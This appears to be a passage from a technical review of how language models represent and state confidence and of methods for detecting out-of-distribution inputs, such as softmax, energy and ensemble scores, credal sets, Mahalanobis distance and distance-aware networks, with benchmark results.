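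Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined how Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B represent their accuracy and their stated confidence. The four datasets covered mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. One linear probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it would state. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output at layer 21 had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. But the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer.

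Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents how likely it is to be right separately from how confident it will claim to be. The cosine between the two probes' directions doesn't establish this on its own. If two hidden units always have nearly the same value, and each probe uses only one of them, the probes will make almost identical predictions even though their directions are perpendicular.

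The result also depends on the method. When Miao and Ungar instead subtracted the average activations of low cases from those of high cases, the similarity reached +0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, but fell to −0.63 if it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response.

Their interventions are better evidence of a gap. When they pushed Llama-3.1-8B's activations along the confidence direction, its average stated confidence on trivia questions varied from 18% to 88%, depending on the strength and sign of the push. They then read the accuracy signal and pushed the stated confidence to match it, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. So the model had the information it needed to state its confidence more accurately, but did not use it well.

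Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that inflate a model's stated confidence. Two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second prompt with the true answer instead. They selected cases where this sharply lowered the model's preference for high numbers, then traced which components caused the difference. These were mostly in layers 24 to 35 of Qwen's 36 and, after further tests, in layers 13 to 27 of Llama's 28.

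The selected cases are unusual because the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one. But changing the ten most important components also improved calibration on the full datasets. On PopQA, ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 in Llama. A milder intervention in Llama gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 instead of 0.161). The intervention that reduced ECE the most therefore somewhat weakened Llama's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

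Training can change the stated number more directly. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model with $2p-p^2$ for a correct answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one, where $p$ is the confidence it states. This reward equals one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score, so the model does best by stating its true probability of being right. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. Before training, the logit lens showed high numbers scoring highest in the late layers for both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers shifted many wrong answers towards low numbers. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues about where the model forms the stated number, but both results depend on the logit lens.

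### Why the studies disagree

Instruction tuning does not fully explain the conflict, although the four models of Joshi and colleagues appear to be base models and most of the later work used tuned ones. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) found the late fall in overconfidence in three instruction-tuned models, using the logit lens and a two-option question about whether a news article was real or fake. Instruction tuning can make final calibration much worse, as the paired comparison by Huang and colleagues shows, but it does not always remove the late correction.

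The studies also measured different things.

| Study | Quantity | Models | Result in the late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Probability of an answer letter | Apparently base | Overconfidence falls |
| Singh and colleagues | Probability of an answer letter | Instruction-tuned | Overconfidence falls |
| Kale | A probe's estimate of correctness | Instruction-tuned | ECE often rises |
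| Huang and colleagues | Token probabilities in answers that end above 95% | Base and instruction-tuned | Confidence rises |
| Zhao and colleagues | Confidence stated in words | Instruction-tuned | Components push the number up |

These results can all be true of one model. Its last layers may lower the probability of the chosen letter, make it harder for a small probe to predict whether the answer is correct, and raise the numerical confidence that the model later states. The results would conflict only if calibration were a single property that varies in degree from layer to layer, which none of the studies shows.

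The late fall in ECE under the logit lens is the best replicated result, since it appeared in seven models from two groups. It is unknown how much of the fall is a real change in the network's uncertainty and how much comes from the lens. The late rise in Kale's probes is less well established, because only one model was measured at its last layer. The evidence that late components inflate stated confidence is stronger, because Zhao and colleagues changed those components and the stated numbers changed too, although they tested only small models.

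### Restyled news articles

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the late correction still occurs when the writing style changes. They used Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on articles from three datasets, PolitiFact, GossipCop and LUN. On the original articles, all nine combinations of model and dataset showed the rise and fall in ECE. Llama-3-8B did best on LUN, with an accuracy of 86.9% and a final ECE of 0.016. On GossipCop, which was harder, the final ECE was between 0.17 and 0.29.

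Earlier work had produced the restyled articles by using GPT-3.5 to rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN or *The New York Times* and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value, and ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. The most damaging set of rewrites reduced accuracy below 50% in all nine combinations. Because each article's style suggested the wrong label, a model that relied on style would do worse than chance.

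Singh and colleagues describe the models as remaining just as confident while the correction breaks down, but Llama-3-8B's confidence on LUN seems to have fallen. Average accuracy on the restyled articles was about 49% and ECE was about 0.34. Average confidence cannot differ from average accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at most about 82%, compared with at least 85% on the original articles. Confidence had been close to 95% in the upper layers, so the last layers still lowered it, but by far too little to match the 49% accuracy.

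In a second test, GPT-3.5 rewrote each article in four tones. Objective and neutral versions changed ECE by between −0.03 and +0.10, while sensational and emotional versions raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. The two ranges do not overlap in any model or dataset, but the rewrites may share patterns specific to GPT-3.5's writing.

Sensational rewrites may mislead the models specifically about whether an article is true, or they may differ so much from the training text that they would harm performance on any task. To distinguish these explanations, Singh and colleagues suggest asking the models to identify the topic of the same rewritten articles. If calibration on topics also collapsed, the cause would be unfamiliar text in general rather than a reliance on style when judging truth.

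## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from confidence and disagreement

When an article or photograph is unlike anything in the training data, a warning helps the model's user more than a better-tuned softmax temperature. The warnings that require the least computation use only the probabilities or logits that a model already produces. They work only if the model's predictions have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, or if several models' predictions disagree on them.

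### Scores from a single prediction

The most common score is one minus the maximum softmax probability, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel used as a baseline in a 2017 paper:

$$s(x)=1-\max_c\,p(y=c\mid x)$$

Entropy, $H(p)$, takes all the classes into account. With two classes, it ranks inputs in the same order as the maximum probability, since both depend only on how far the probabilities are from one half. With three classes, the rankings can differ. For example, probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0 have a lower maximum than 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175, but they also have a lower entropy, at 0.97 bits compared with 1.28. The first input therefore looks more unfamiliar than the second when scored by maximum probability, but less unfamiliar when scored by entropy.

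Energy, which Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed for OOD detection in 2020, uses the logits before the softmax:

$$E(x)=-\ln\sum_c e^{z_c}$$

Inputs with higher energy are treated as less familiar. Logits of (10, 8) and (2, 0) both give the first class a probability of 0.88, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Their energies are −10.1 and −2.1, so energy can identify an input whose logits are all low. However, adding a constant to all of an input's logits does not change the training loss, so the loss does not directly tie their overall level to familiarity. Only experiments can show whether that level helps detect unfamiliar inputs.

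### Scores from disagreement

Mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy decomposition, requires several predictions for the same input.

The $M$ networks of a deep ensemble usually start training from different random weights. Storage and the computation needed for training and prediction all grow in proportion to $M$.

Monte Carlo dropout stores one network but runs it many times per input. If only the last few layers use dropout, the earlier layers need to run just once.

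A Laplace approximation treats the posterior over the weights as a Gaussian centred on the trained values, with a covariance that comes from the curvature of the loss around them. The last-layer version keeps all the other weights fixed. If $\phi(x)$ is the vector of features that enters the last layer, each logit then has the distribution

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N\big(w_c^\top\phi(x),\;\phi(x)^\top S_c\,\phi(x)\big)$$

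where $w_c$ are the trained weights for class $c$ and $S_c$ is their covariance. One pass through the network gives $\phi(x)$. Drawing a hundred sets of logits and applying the softmax to each is cheap, and the results play the role of ensemble members.

### Evidential models and credal sets

An evidential classifier predicts a distribution over probabilities in one pass. Its outputs $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probability vectors, and they give both a prediction and an uncertainty called vacuity:

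$$\bar p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_j\alpha_j},\qquad \text{vacuity}=\frac{K}{\sum_j\alpha_j}$$

Each $\alpha_k$ is usually one plus the "evidence" for class $k$. A cat-or-dog model with $\alpha=(1,1)$ has no evidence, so it gives each animal 50% with a vacuity of 1. With $\alpha=(50,50)$ the probabilities are the same but the vacuity is 0.02, which would suit a blurred but otherwise familiar photograph. Training data contain labels but not correct amounts of evidence, so the vacuity depends heavily on the loss function. Evidential models also exist for numerical predictions. Gruich, Yao and colleagues (2026) chose one in *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction*, partly because it avoids the repeated passes that dropout and ensembles need.

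A credal set is a convex set of plausible probability distributions, with no weights to say which are more plausible. One way to build it is to take the lowest and highest probability that any ensemble member gives to each class, and include every distribution within those limits. Two measures of its size are

$$H_{\text{diff}}=\max_{p\in\mathcal K}H(p)-\min_{p\in\mathcal K}H(p),\qquad \text{GH}=\sum_{Q}m(Q)\log_2|Q|$$

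The second is the generalised Hartley measure, in which $Q$ runs over all groups of classes and $m(Q)$ is the probability that the set assigns to a group without dividing it among the group's classes. Suppose the only classes are cat and dog, and two members give cat probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each class then gets at least 0.4, which leaves 0.2 undivided, so the measure is 0.2, while mutual information and the entropy difference are both only 0.03. But computing the measure requires a sum over $2^K$ groups, which is 1,024 for ten classes and about $10^{301}$ for a thousand.

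| Method | Passes through the network per input | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, entropy, energy | 1 | None |
| Deep ensemble | One per member, often 5 or 10 | Training and storing every member |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Often 10 to 100 | None |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 | A curvature calculation after training, and repeated draws of the logits |
| Evidential model | 1 | Training with a special loss |
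| Credal set from an ensemble | One per member | As for an ensemble, plus computing the set's size |

### Why ReLU classifiers become more confident far from the data

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and in each region its logits are linear functions of the input. Start at the origin and move in a fixed direction $v$, so that $x=tv$. Since the regions are convex and finite in number, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, every logit is a straight line in $t$:

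$$z_c(tv)=a_c\,t+b_c$$

If class 1 has the steepest slope, its probability is

$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{c\ne1}e^{-(a_1-a_c)t-(b_1-b_c)}}\;\to\;1\quad\text{as }t\to\infty$$

For a two-class model with equal intercepts and slopes that differ by 0.5, the confidence is 73% at $t=2$, 99.3% at $t=10$ and 99.995% at $t=20$. The confidence approaches 1 as $t$ grows unless two classes tie exactly for the steepest slope, which happens, for instance, when every unit in the last hidden layer has switched off. Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf published this argument in 2019.

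Other scores also fail along this ray. If any logit rises with $t$, energy falls without limit, so the input is scored as increasingly familiar. In an evidential classifier whose evidence is $e^{z_k}$, the evidence grows exponentially and vacuity tends to zero. In an ensemble, each member becomes certain of some class. Mutual information tends to zero if all the members predict the same class, but to 0.88 bits if seven of ten predict cat and three predict dog. Its ability to detect inputs far from the data therefore depends on whether the members extrapolate differently.

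A Gaussian over the last layer's weights limits the problem. Agustinus Kristiadi and colleagues proved in 2020 that Gaussian approximations of this sort keep a two-class ReLU network's confidence away from 1. Along the ray, the mean and standard deviation of the gap between two logits both grow in proportion to $t$. If the mean grows by $a$ per unit of distance and the standard deviation by $s$, the averaged probability tends to $\Phi(a/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This limit is 0.84 when $a=s$, but it is 0.999 when $a=3s$, which is still of little use as a warning.

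The argument is about very distant inputs, but pixel values have a fixed range, so a photograph of an aeroplane can't be arbitrarily far from photographs of cats. The argument also doesn't apply to networks that normalise each input's features just before the final map, as many transformers do, because normalising keeps the logits bounded.

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested six classification methods on inputs far from the training data. They used two synthetic datasets with known class probabilities, each made up of two overlapping classes of points in a plane, with tails that began 20 to 30 units from the centre. Four of the methods were neural networks (an ensemble, an ensemble with a loss that encourages disagreement, Monte Carlo dropout and an evidential model). The other two were a Gaussian process classifier and a Dirichlet process mixture,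 which estimates densities. All six were reasonably well calibrated on new points from the training distribution.

On points 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units away, most of the ReLU networks gave probabilities close to 1, with almost no spread between ensemble members or dropout samples. The Gaussian process stayed near 0.5, with high uncertainty. The mixture started near 0.5 but drifted towards 1 with more training data, which Grefsrud and colleagues suspect was a numerical error. They also tried many network sizes and training settings, some of which gave less extreme probabilities far away, but those networks had learned the task poorly. Replacing ReLU with tanh, an activation function that levels off, helped only in some cases.

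The Gaussian process failed in a different way when Grefsrud and colleagues gave both classes the same distribution. Its fitted variance shrank towards zero as they added data. Its probabilities correctly stayed near 0.5, but its estimated uncertainty was close to zero everywhere.

### How calibration and detection are related

Calibration on familiar inputs does not constrain confidence on unfamiliar ones. For example, two models can make identical predictions on cats and dogs, and so have the same ECE, but differ in how well their confidence separates these animals from aeroplanes. A model that gives aeroplanes the same distribution of confidences as animals has an AUROC of 0.5, while one that gives every aeroplane a confidence of 0.5 and every animal a higher confidence has an AUROC of 1.

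Conversely, temperature scaling can correct calibration without changing detection. In a two-class model, the confidence at temperature $T$ is $\sigma(|z_1-z_2|/T)$, which increases with the gap between the logits at any $T$. The temperature therefore affects ECE but not the ranking of inputs by confidence, so AUROC and FPR@95 stay the same.

With three or more classes the ranking can change.

| Logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=3$ |
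|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −20) | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.79 | 0.49 |

The first input looks more unfamiliar at a temperature of 1, and the second at a temperature of 3. At low temperatures, confidence depends almost entirely on the gap between the top two logits, which is 1 for the first input and 2 for the second. At high temperatures it is approximately

$$\frac1K+\frac{z_{\max}-\bar z}{KT}$$

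where $\bar z$ is the average logit. What matters then is how far the top logit is above the average, and the −20 puts the first input well ahead. A fitted temperature can therefore raise or lower AUROC in a model with many classes. Since the fitting uses only familiar inputs, any gain in detection is a by-product.

Adding OOD inputs to the calibration set doesn't guarantee detection either. Suppose half the set comes from new classes, so a ten-class model gets all of those inputs wrong, and it gets 90% of the familiar half right. If the model assigns 45% confidence to every input, it is perfectly calibrated on this set, but its AUROC for detecting the unfamiliar inputs is 0.5.

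Where data are scarce, calibration and caution can even conflict. Suppose $s$ of the $N$ training points in some region belong to class 1. A Bayesian estimate of that class's probability, with a symmetric prior of strength $\alpha$, is

$$\hat p=\frac{s+\alpha}{N+2\alpha}$$

Grefsrud and colleagues point out that this estimate is unbiased only if $\alpha=0$, but then a single point of class 1 gives a probability of 1 with no uncertainty. With $\alpha=1$, the same point gives a more sensible 2/3, and a region with no points gives 1/2. The choice of $\alpha$ hardly matters when there is plenty of data. In one of their datasets, the networks' extreme probabilities in the tail happened to match the truth almost perfectly, while the Gaussian process gave probabilities closer to 0.5 and was worse calibrated there.

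### Benchmark results

*probly* (Hofman, Damke et al., November 2026) compared 23 methods under one protocol. The team fine-tuned a pretrained 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet and trained an 18-layer ResNet from scratch for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, the near-OOD images came from SSB-hard, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's, and NINCO, whose images people had checked one by one for ImageNet objects. The far-OOD images were wildlife photographs from iNaturalist and pictures of textures. The team ranked images by the epistemic measure from each method's original paper, which is mutual information for ensembles, dropout and Laplace. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over three runs, for about half of the methods.

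| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 100 passes | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Factorised Bayesian network | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
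| Deep ensemble, 10 members | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal set from the same ensemble | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Credal set from relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.917 | 0.951 |
| Credal set from one network | 0.644 | 0.678 | 0.616 | 0.600 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

No method scored above 0.806 on near-OOD ImageNet, so even the best one ranks about one pair in five in the wrong order. The ten-member ensemble improved on the single network by only 0.006 there, although ensembles took about 25 hours to train and single models about three. The ensemble's members all started from the same pretrained weights, which probably made them too similar. On CIFAR-10, where the members started from random weights, the gain was 0.029.

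A single network with a fitted temperature did slightly better than the ensemble on near-OOD ImageNet. Temperature scaling does not change the predicted classes, so the gain comes from reordering the images by uncertainty, as in the three-class example. The same reordering made the scores worse at finding the network's own mistakes on ImageNet. With the most uncertain predictions rejected first, the area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate fell from 0.927 to 0.914. Label smoothing, another popular calibration method, trains on slightly softened labels. It left detection on ImageNet almost unchanged but lowered AUROC on near-OOD CIFAR-10 from 0.872 to 0.767.

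The evidential models did worse than the single network on both datasets. The posterior network, which derives its evidence from estimated densities of features, came last on ImageNet. It did much better on CIFAR-10, perhaps because ImageNet required it to estimate a density for each of a thousand classes. But a successor, the natural posterior network, scored 0.256 and 0.220 on CIFAR-10, so it was usually more uncertain about familiar images than about unfamiliar ones. Grefsrud and colleagues found another fault in their evidential model: its average uncertainty on test points rose with more training data, although epistemic uncertainty should fall.

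The credal results are better evidence about uncertainty measures than about training, because one of the credal methods reused the deep ensemble's ten networks. Replacing mutual information with the entropy difference raised AUROC in all four columns. But a credal set doesn't guarantee good detection, since the version built around a single network was the second worst method on ImageNet.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers looked at the choice of measure directly. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, define epistemic uncertainty as the expected reduction in a penalty from learning the true class probabilities. The logarithmic score gives mutual information. The Brier score gives the average squared distance between the members' probabilities and their mean. The zero-one loss, which penalises only wrong answers, gives

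$$\frac1M\sum_{m}\Big(\max_k p_{m,k}-p_{m,\hat k}\Big)$$

where $M$ is the number of members, $p_{m,k}$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$, and $\hat k$ is the ensemble's top answer. This is zero whenever all the members choose the same answer, however different their confidences are.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and used dropout, an ensemble or a Laplace approximation to get several predictions for each input. The OOD data came from CIFAR-100, SVHN and the scene dataset Places365. Mutual information had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of method and OOD dataset, beating the Brier version by 0.004 to 0.013 and the zero-one version by 0.037 to 0.134. The ranking changed on other tasks, where the zero-one version was best for choosing which examples to label next, and total uncertainty based on the same loss that scored the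 predictions was best for deciding which predictions to reject. The researchers caution that mutual information's advantage may depend on the kind of shift. Others object that such scores measure the wrong thing altogether.

That study compared mutual information with only two other measures. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared it with five in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*. They used six kinds of model, including deep ensembles, dropout and factorised Bayesian networks. They built both a credal set and an equally weighted distribution from each model's predictions, so differences in accuracy could not affect the comparison. The OOD data for a ship classifier were artificially corrupted images and ships from other datasets, both of which are closer to covariate shift than to new classes. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six kinds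 of model.

| Measure | Ships, other datasets | Ships, corrupted | CIFAR-10 and SVHN | CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.869 | 0.825 | 0.766 | 0.864 |
| Variance | 0.866 | 0.830 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.882 | 0.851 | 0.817 | 0.873 |
| Credal, entropy difference | 0.852 | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.874 |
| Credal, maximum mean imprecision | 0.877 | 0.846 | 0.804 | 0.863 |
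| Credal, generalised Hartley | 0.886 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.880 |

The generalised Hartley measure performed best on all four pairs, but it is impractical for ImageNet because it sums over $2^K$ groups. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the members' probabilities lie from a central prediction, scored within 0.013 of it and needs no credal set. The entropy difference performed worst on both ship datasets, although it had beaten mutual information in the November 2026 benchmark. Neither sets nor distributions were better for every measure, and Wang and colleagues conclude that reliable uncertainty estimates depend jointly on the measure and on the choice between a set and a distribution.

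AUROC values from different papers are not comparable, even for the same pair of datasets. For an ensemble of 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN with mutual information, the 2025 study reports 0.872 and the 2026 benchmark reports 0.948. This 0.076 difference is larger than most differences between measures within either the 2025 study or the table above.

### When ensemble disagreement misleads

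To save computation, ten separately trained heads can share every layer of a network except the last. In the 2026 benchmark, Hofman and colleagues found that disagreement between such heads detected OOD images no better than chance on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 0.502 and 0.498. Fitting a linear softmax layer to fixed features is a convex problem, so heads with different starting weights approach the same solution. Any disagreement that remains comes mostly from incomplete training. On ImageNet the AUROCs were higher, at 0.681 and 0.733, but still well below the single network's.

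Sharing fixed features can also make disagreement respond to label noise. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, randomly replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels in CIFAR-10. This adds noise but does not make any image less familiar, so ideally only aleatoric uncertainty would change. When they trained a whole Bayesian network, mutual information changed by at most 0.04% for each 1% rise in aleatoric uncertainty. With a Bayesian head on a frozen pretrained network, it changed by 0.74% to 1.83%. A detector that uses the frozen network could therefore flag familiar images because their labels were noisy. They did not test Laplace approximations, so the result may not extend to the last-layer version.

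The disagreement score that rises most on average for unfamiliar inputs is not always the best at detecting them. Toure and Stephens trained a model to predict deaths among adults in intensive care and tested it on records of newborns. The variance between the model's sampled predictions was on average 1.71 times as high for newborns as for adults, while mutual information was 1.61 times as high. Yet variance had the lower AUROC, 0.778 against 0.802, because its values overlapped more between the two groups. An approximation to mutual information, calculated by dividing each class's variance by twice its average probability and adding up the results, reached 0.815, but its improvement over mutual information was smaller than the variation between runs. In both this test and their test on images, all the disagreement scores beat the maximum probability, which had an AUROC of 0.688 on the newborns.

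Disagreement also misses errors that all the members share. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated two-class ensembles in which member $m$ returns the logit

$$a_m=y\mu+u+\varepsilon_m$$

where $y$ is the true label (1 or −1), $\mu$ is the strength of the signal, $u$ is noise common to all the members, and $\varepsilon_m$ is noise specific to one. In some cases, which represent shifted inputs, $\varepsilon_m$ had a larger variance. The question was which 10% of cases to send to a human reviewer. Ranking cases by disagreement caught fewer of the ensemble's errors than ranking by the entropy of its average prediction in all 40 settings, by 13 to 65 percentage points.

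Averaging over more members cancels $\varepsilon_m$ but leaves $u$, so the errors of a large ensemble come mostly from $u$. Members disagree only because of $\varepsilon_m$. In the settings where shifted cases had the most extra noise, the deficit grew from 13 points with three members to 57 with fifty. The simulation uses idealised networks and covers misclassified inputs but not new classes. However, the ReLU ensembles of Grefsrud and colleagues showed the same weakness far from their training data, where nearly all members gave the same extreme probability.

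## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from hidden-layer features

When every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake, their predictions do not reveal it. The hidden layers of a single network still may, because an aeroplane misclassified as a cat can have features unlike those of any cat in the training set. Feature-based detectors record a layer's activations on the training images and measure how far a new input's activations are from them.

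### Measuring distance in feature space

The best-known score is the Mahalanobis distance, which Kimin Lee and colleagues applied to deep networks in 2018. Let $z$ be an input's feature vector, usually from the penultimate layer, just before the logits. Let $\mu_k$ be the average feature vector of class $k$ in the training set, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the features around their class means, which all classes share. Then

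$$\text{MD}_k(z)=(z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k),\qquad s(x)=\min_k \text{MD}_k(z)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ measures each direction in units of its own spread. Suppose a network has only two features. Cats average (0, 0) and dogs average (6, 0). Within each class, the first feature has variance 4 and the second has variance 0.25. The classifier confidences below are calculated from these distributions, assuming equal numbers of cats and dogs.

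| Input | Features | Ordinary distance to nearest mean | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cat | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 98.9% |
| A | (−3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | −0.52 | 99.99% |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 16 | −0.69 | 98.9% |
| C | (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 50% |

B is nearer to the cats than A is in ordinary distance, but it is four standard deviations away in a direction in which cats hardly vary. The classifier is as confident about B as about the average cat because the second feature doesn't help to tell cats from dogs. We can therefore detect B from its Mahalanobis distance but not from the classifier's confidence.

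The Mahalanobis distance's sensitivity to low-variance directions can also be a weakness. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) tested a network trained on CIFAR-100, using CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The CIFAR-10 images had larger distances than the CIFAR-100 images only in the 120 directions with the most variance. In the other directions the two datasets had similar distances, and together these added enough noise to limit AUROC to 0.75.

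Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features regardless of class:

$$\text{RMD}_k(z)=\text{MD}_k(z)-\text{MD}_0(z)$$

The directions in which the classes do not differ then cancel out, and AUROC rose to 0.81. In the two-feature example, the overall Gaussian has mean (3, 0) and variances of 13 and 0.25, so the second feature cancels exactly. C, which lies halfway between the classes, becomes the most suspicious input, but B now scores like an average cat.

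Relative distance and confidence agree about B and C, which may explain why relative distance improved so little on confidence. In three tests by Ren and colleagues on networks trained from scratch, its AUROC was 0.012 to 0.159 higher than that of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, but only 0.004 to 0.025 higher than that of the maximum softmax probability. With a pretrained Vision Transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the ordinary distance did slightly better than the relative distance, at 0.944 against 0.931.

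The Gaussian assumption causes other problems. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) trace the method's uneven results across networks to the lengths of the feature vectors, which vary far too much to fit Gaussians with a shared covariance. Scaling every feature vector to length 1 before fitting improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models. The smallest variances are also hard to estimate. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) used a detector with 77 measurements per input and moved the estimated covariance part of the way towards equal variance in every direction, which raised AUROC in most settings, by up to 0.08.

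Nearest-neighbour detection, which Yiyou Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022, drops the Gaussian assumption. It scales the features to length 1 and uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example as the score. If the features of one class formed a ring, their mean would lie in the empty centre, and an input there would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero despite being far from its nearest neighbours. However, nearest-neighbour detection needs much more storage than the Mahalanobis distance. A 50-layer ResNet has 2,048 penultimate features, so keeping them for ImageNet's 1.3 million training images takes about 2.6 billion numbers, while the class means and covariance take about 6 million.

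### Feature collapse

A distance score can use only the information the layer keeps. If the network in the example computed only the first feature, B and the average cat would have identical features, and no score based on that layer could tell them apart. This is called feature collapse. Training a network to label cats and dogs doesn't reward it for keeping details that would distinguish an aeroplane. The same over-compression may be what harms calibration in the top layers.

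Further training can therefore hurt detection while improving the classifier. When Ren and colleagues trained a network to classify DNA sequences, its test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7% between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, but the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53. Collapse can explain at most part of this drop, because relative distance still reached 0.69 on the final features. The features still held some useful information, but the ordinary distance weighted it badly. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) gives more direct evidence that collapse hurts detection. It reports that center loss, a training penalty that pulls features towards their class centres, made OOD detection worse.

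### Networks built to preserve distance

One response is to design the network so that dissimilar inputs keep dissimilar features. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) start from the worst case, in which unfamiliar inputs may have any labels. They prove that the safest prediction, under the Brier or logarithmic score, is a weighted average of the model's own probabilities and an even split across the classes, where the weight on the model's probabilities is the chance that the input is familiar. If a two-class model assigns 95% to "cat" for a photograph with a 60% chance of being familiar, the prediction should be $0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5=0.77$. The model therefore needs some measure of distance from the training data.

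That places a condition on the features $h(x)$. For any two inputs,

$$L_1\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\le\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert\le L_2\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert,\qquad 0<L_1<1<L_2$$

The lower bound prevents collapse, in which different inputs share the same features, and the upper bound keeps a trivial change to the input from causing a large change in the features.

Liu and colleagues enforce the condition with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. In a residual network each block computes $x+g(x)$. If $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $\alpha<1$, the block multiplies them by a factor between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$. These limits compound with depth, so with $\alpha=0.5$, ten blocks could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size or stretch it 58-fold. The guarantee therefore stops different inputs from having identical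 features, but their features can still be very close together.

Which distance the network preserves also matters. Two photographs of one dog in different light can be farther apart in pixels than photographs of a dog and a fox in the same light. Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together usually favour a meaningful distance over a pixel-based one, but spectral normalisation does not use any information about meaning.

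The output layer must also respond to distance, since an ordinary one can become more confident far from the data. Liu and colleagues replace the ordinary layer with a Gaussian process, whose variance depends on distance from the training features. After one noiseless observation, for example, the variance at a distance $d$ is $1-e^{-d^2}$, which is 0 at the observed point, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. An exact Gaussian process would be too slow, so they approximate it with a Bayesian linear model on random cosine features, which needs only one pass per input. They found the method competitive with deep ensembles on CIFAR images and on requests to a chatbot. The longer version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), adds that the method and ensembles complement each other.

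Two related designs use simpler scores. In 2020, Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed a radial basis head that gives each class a centre $e_c$ in feature space and computes a similarity $\exp(-\lVert h-e_c\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 0.61 at a distance of $\sigma$ and 0.01 at $3\sigma$. Unlike softmax probabilities, the similarities need not add up to one, so an aeroplane can score low for both cat and dog. Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues instead keep the softmax for classification and use Gaussian discriminant analysis after training, fitting a Gaussian with its own covariance to each class's features. A blurred cat should then have uncertain class probabilities but a high feature density, while an aeroplane should have a low density.

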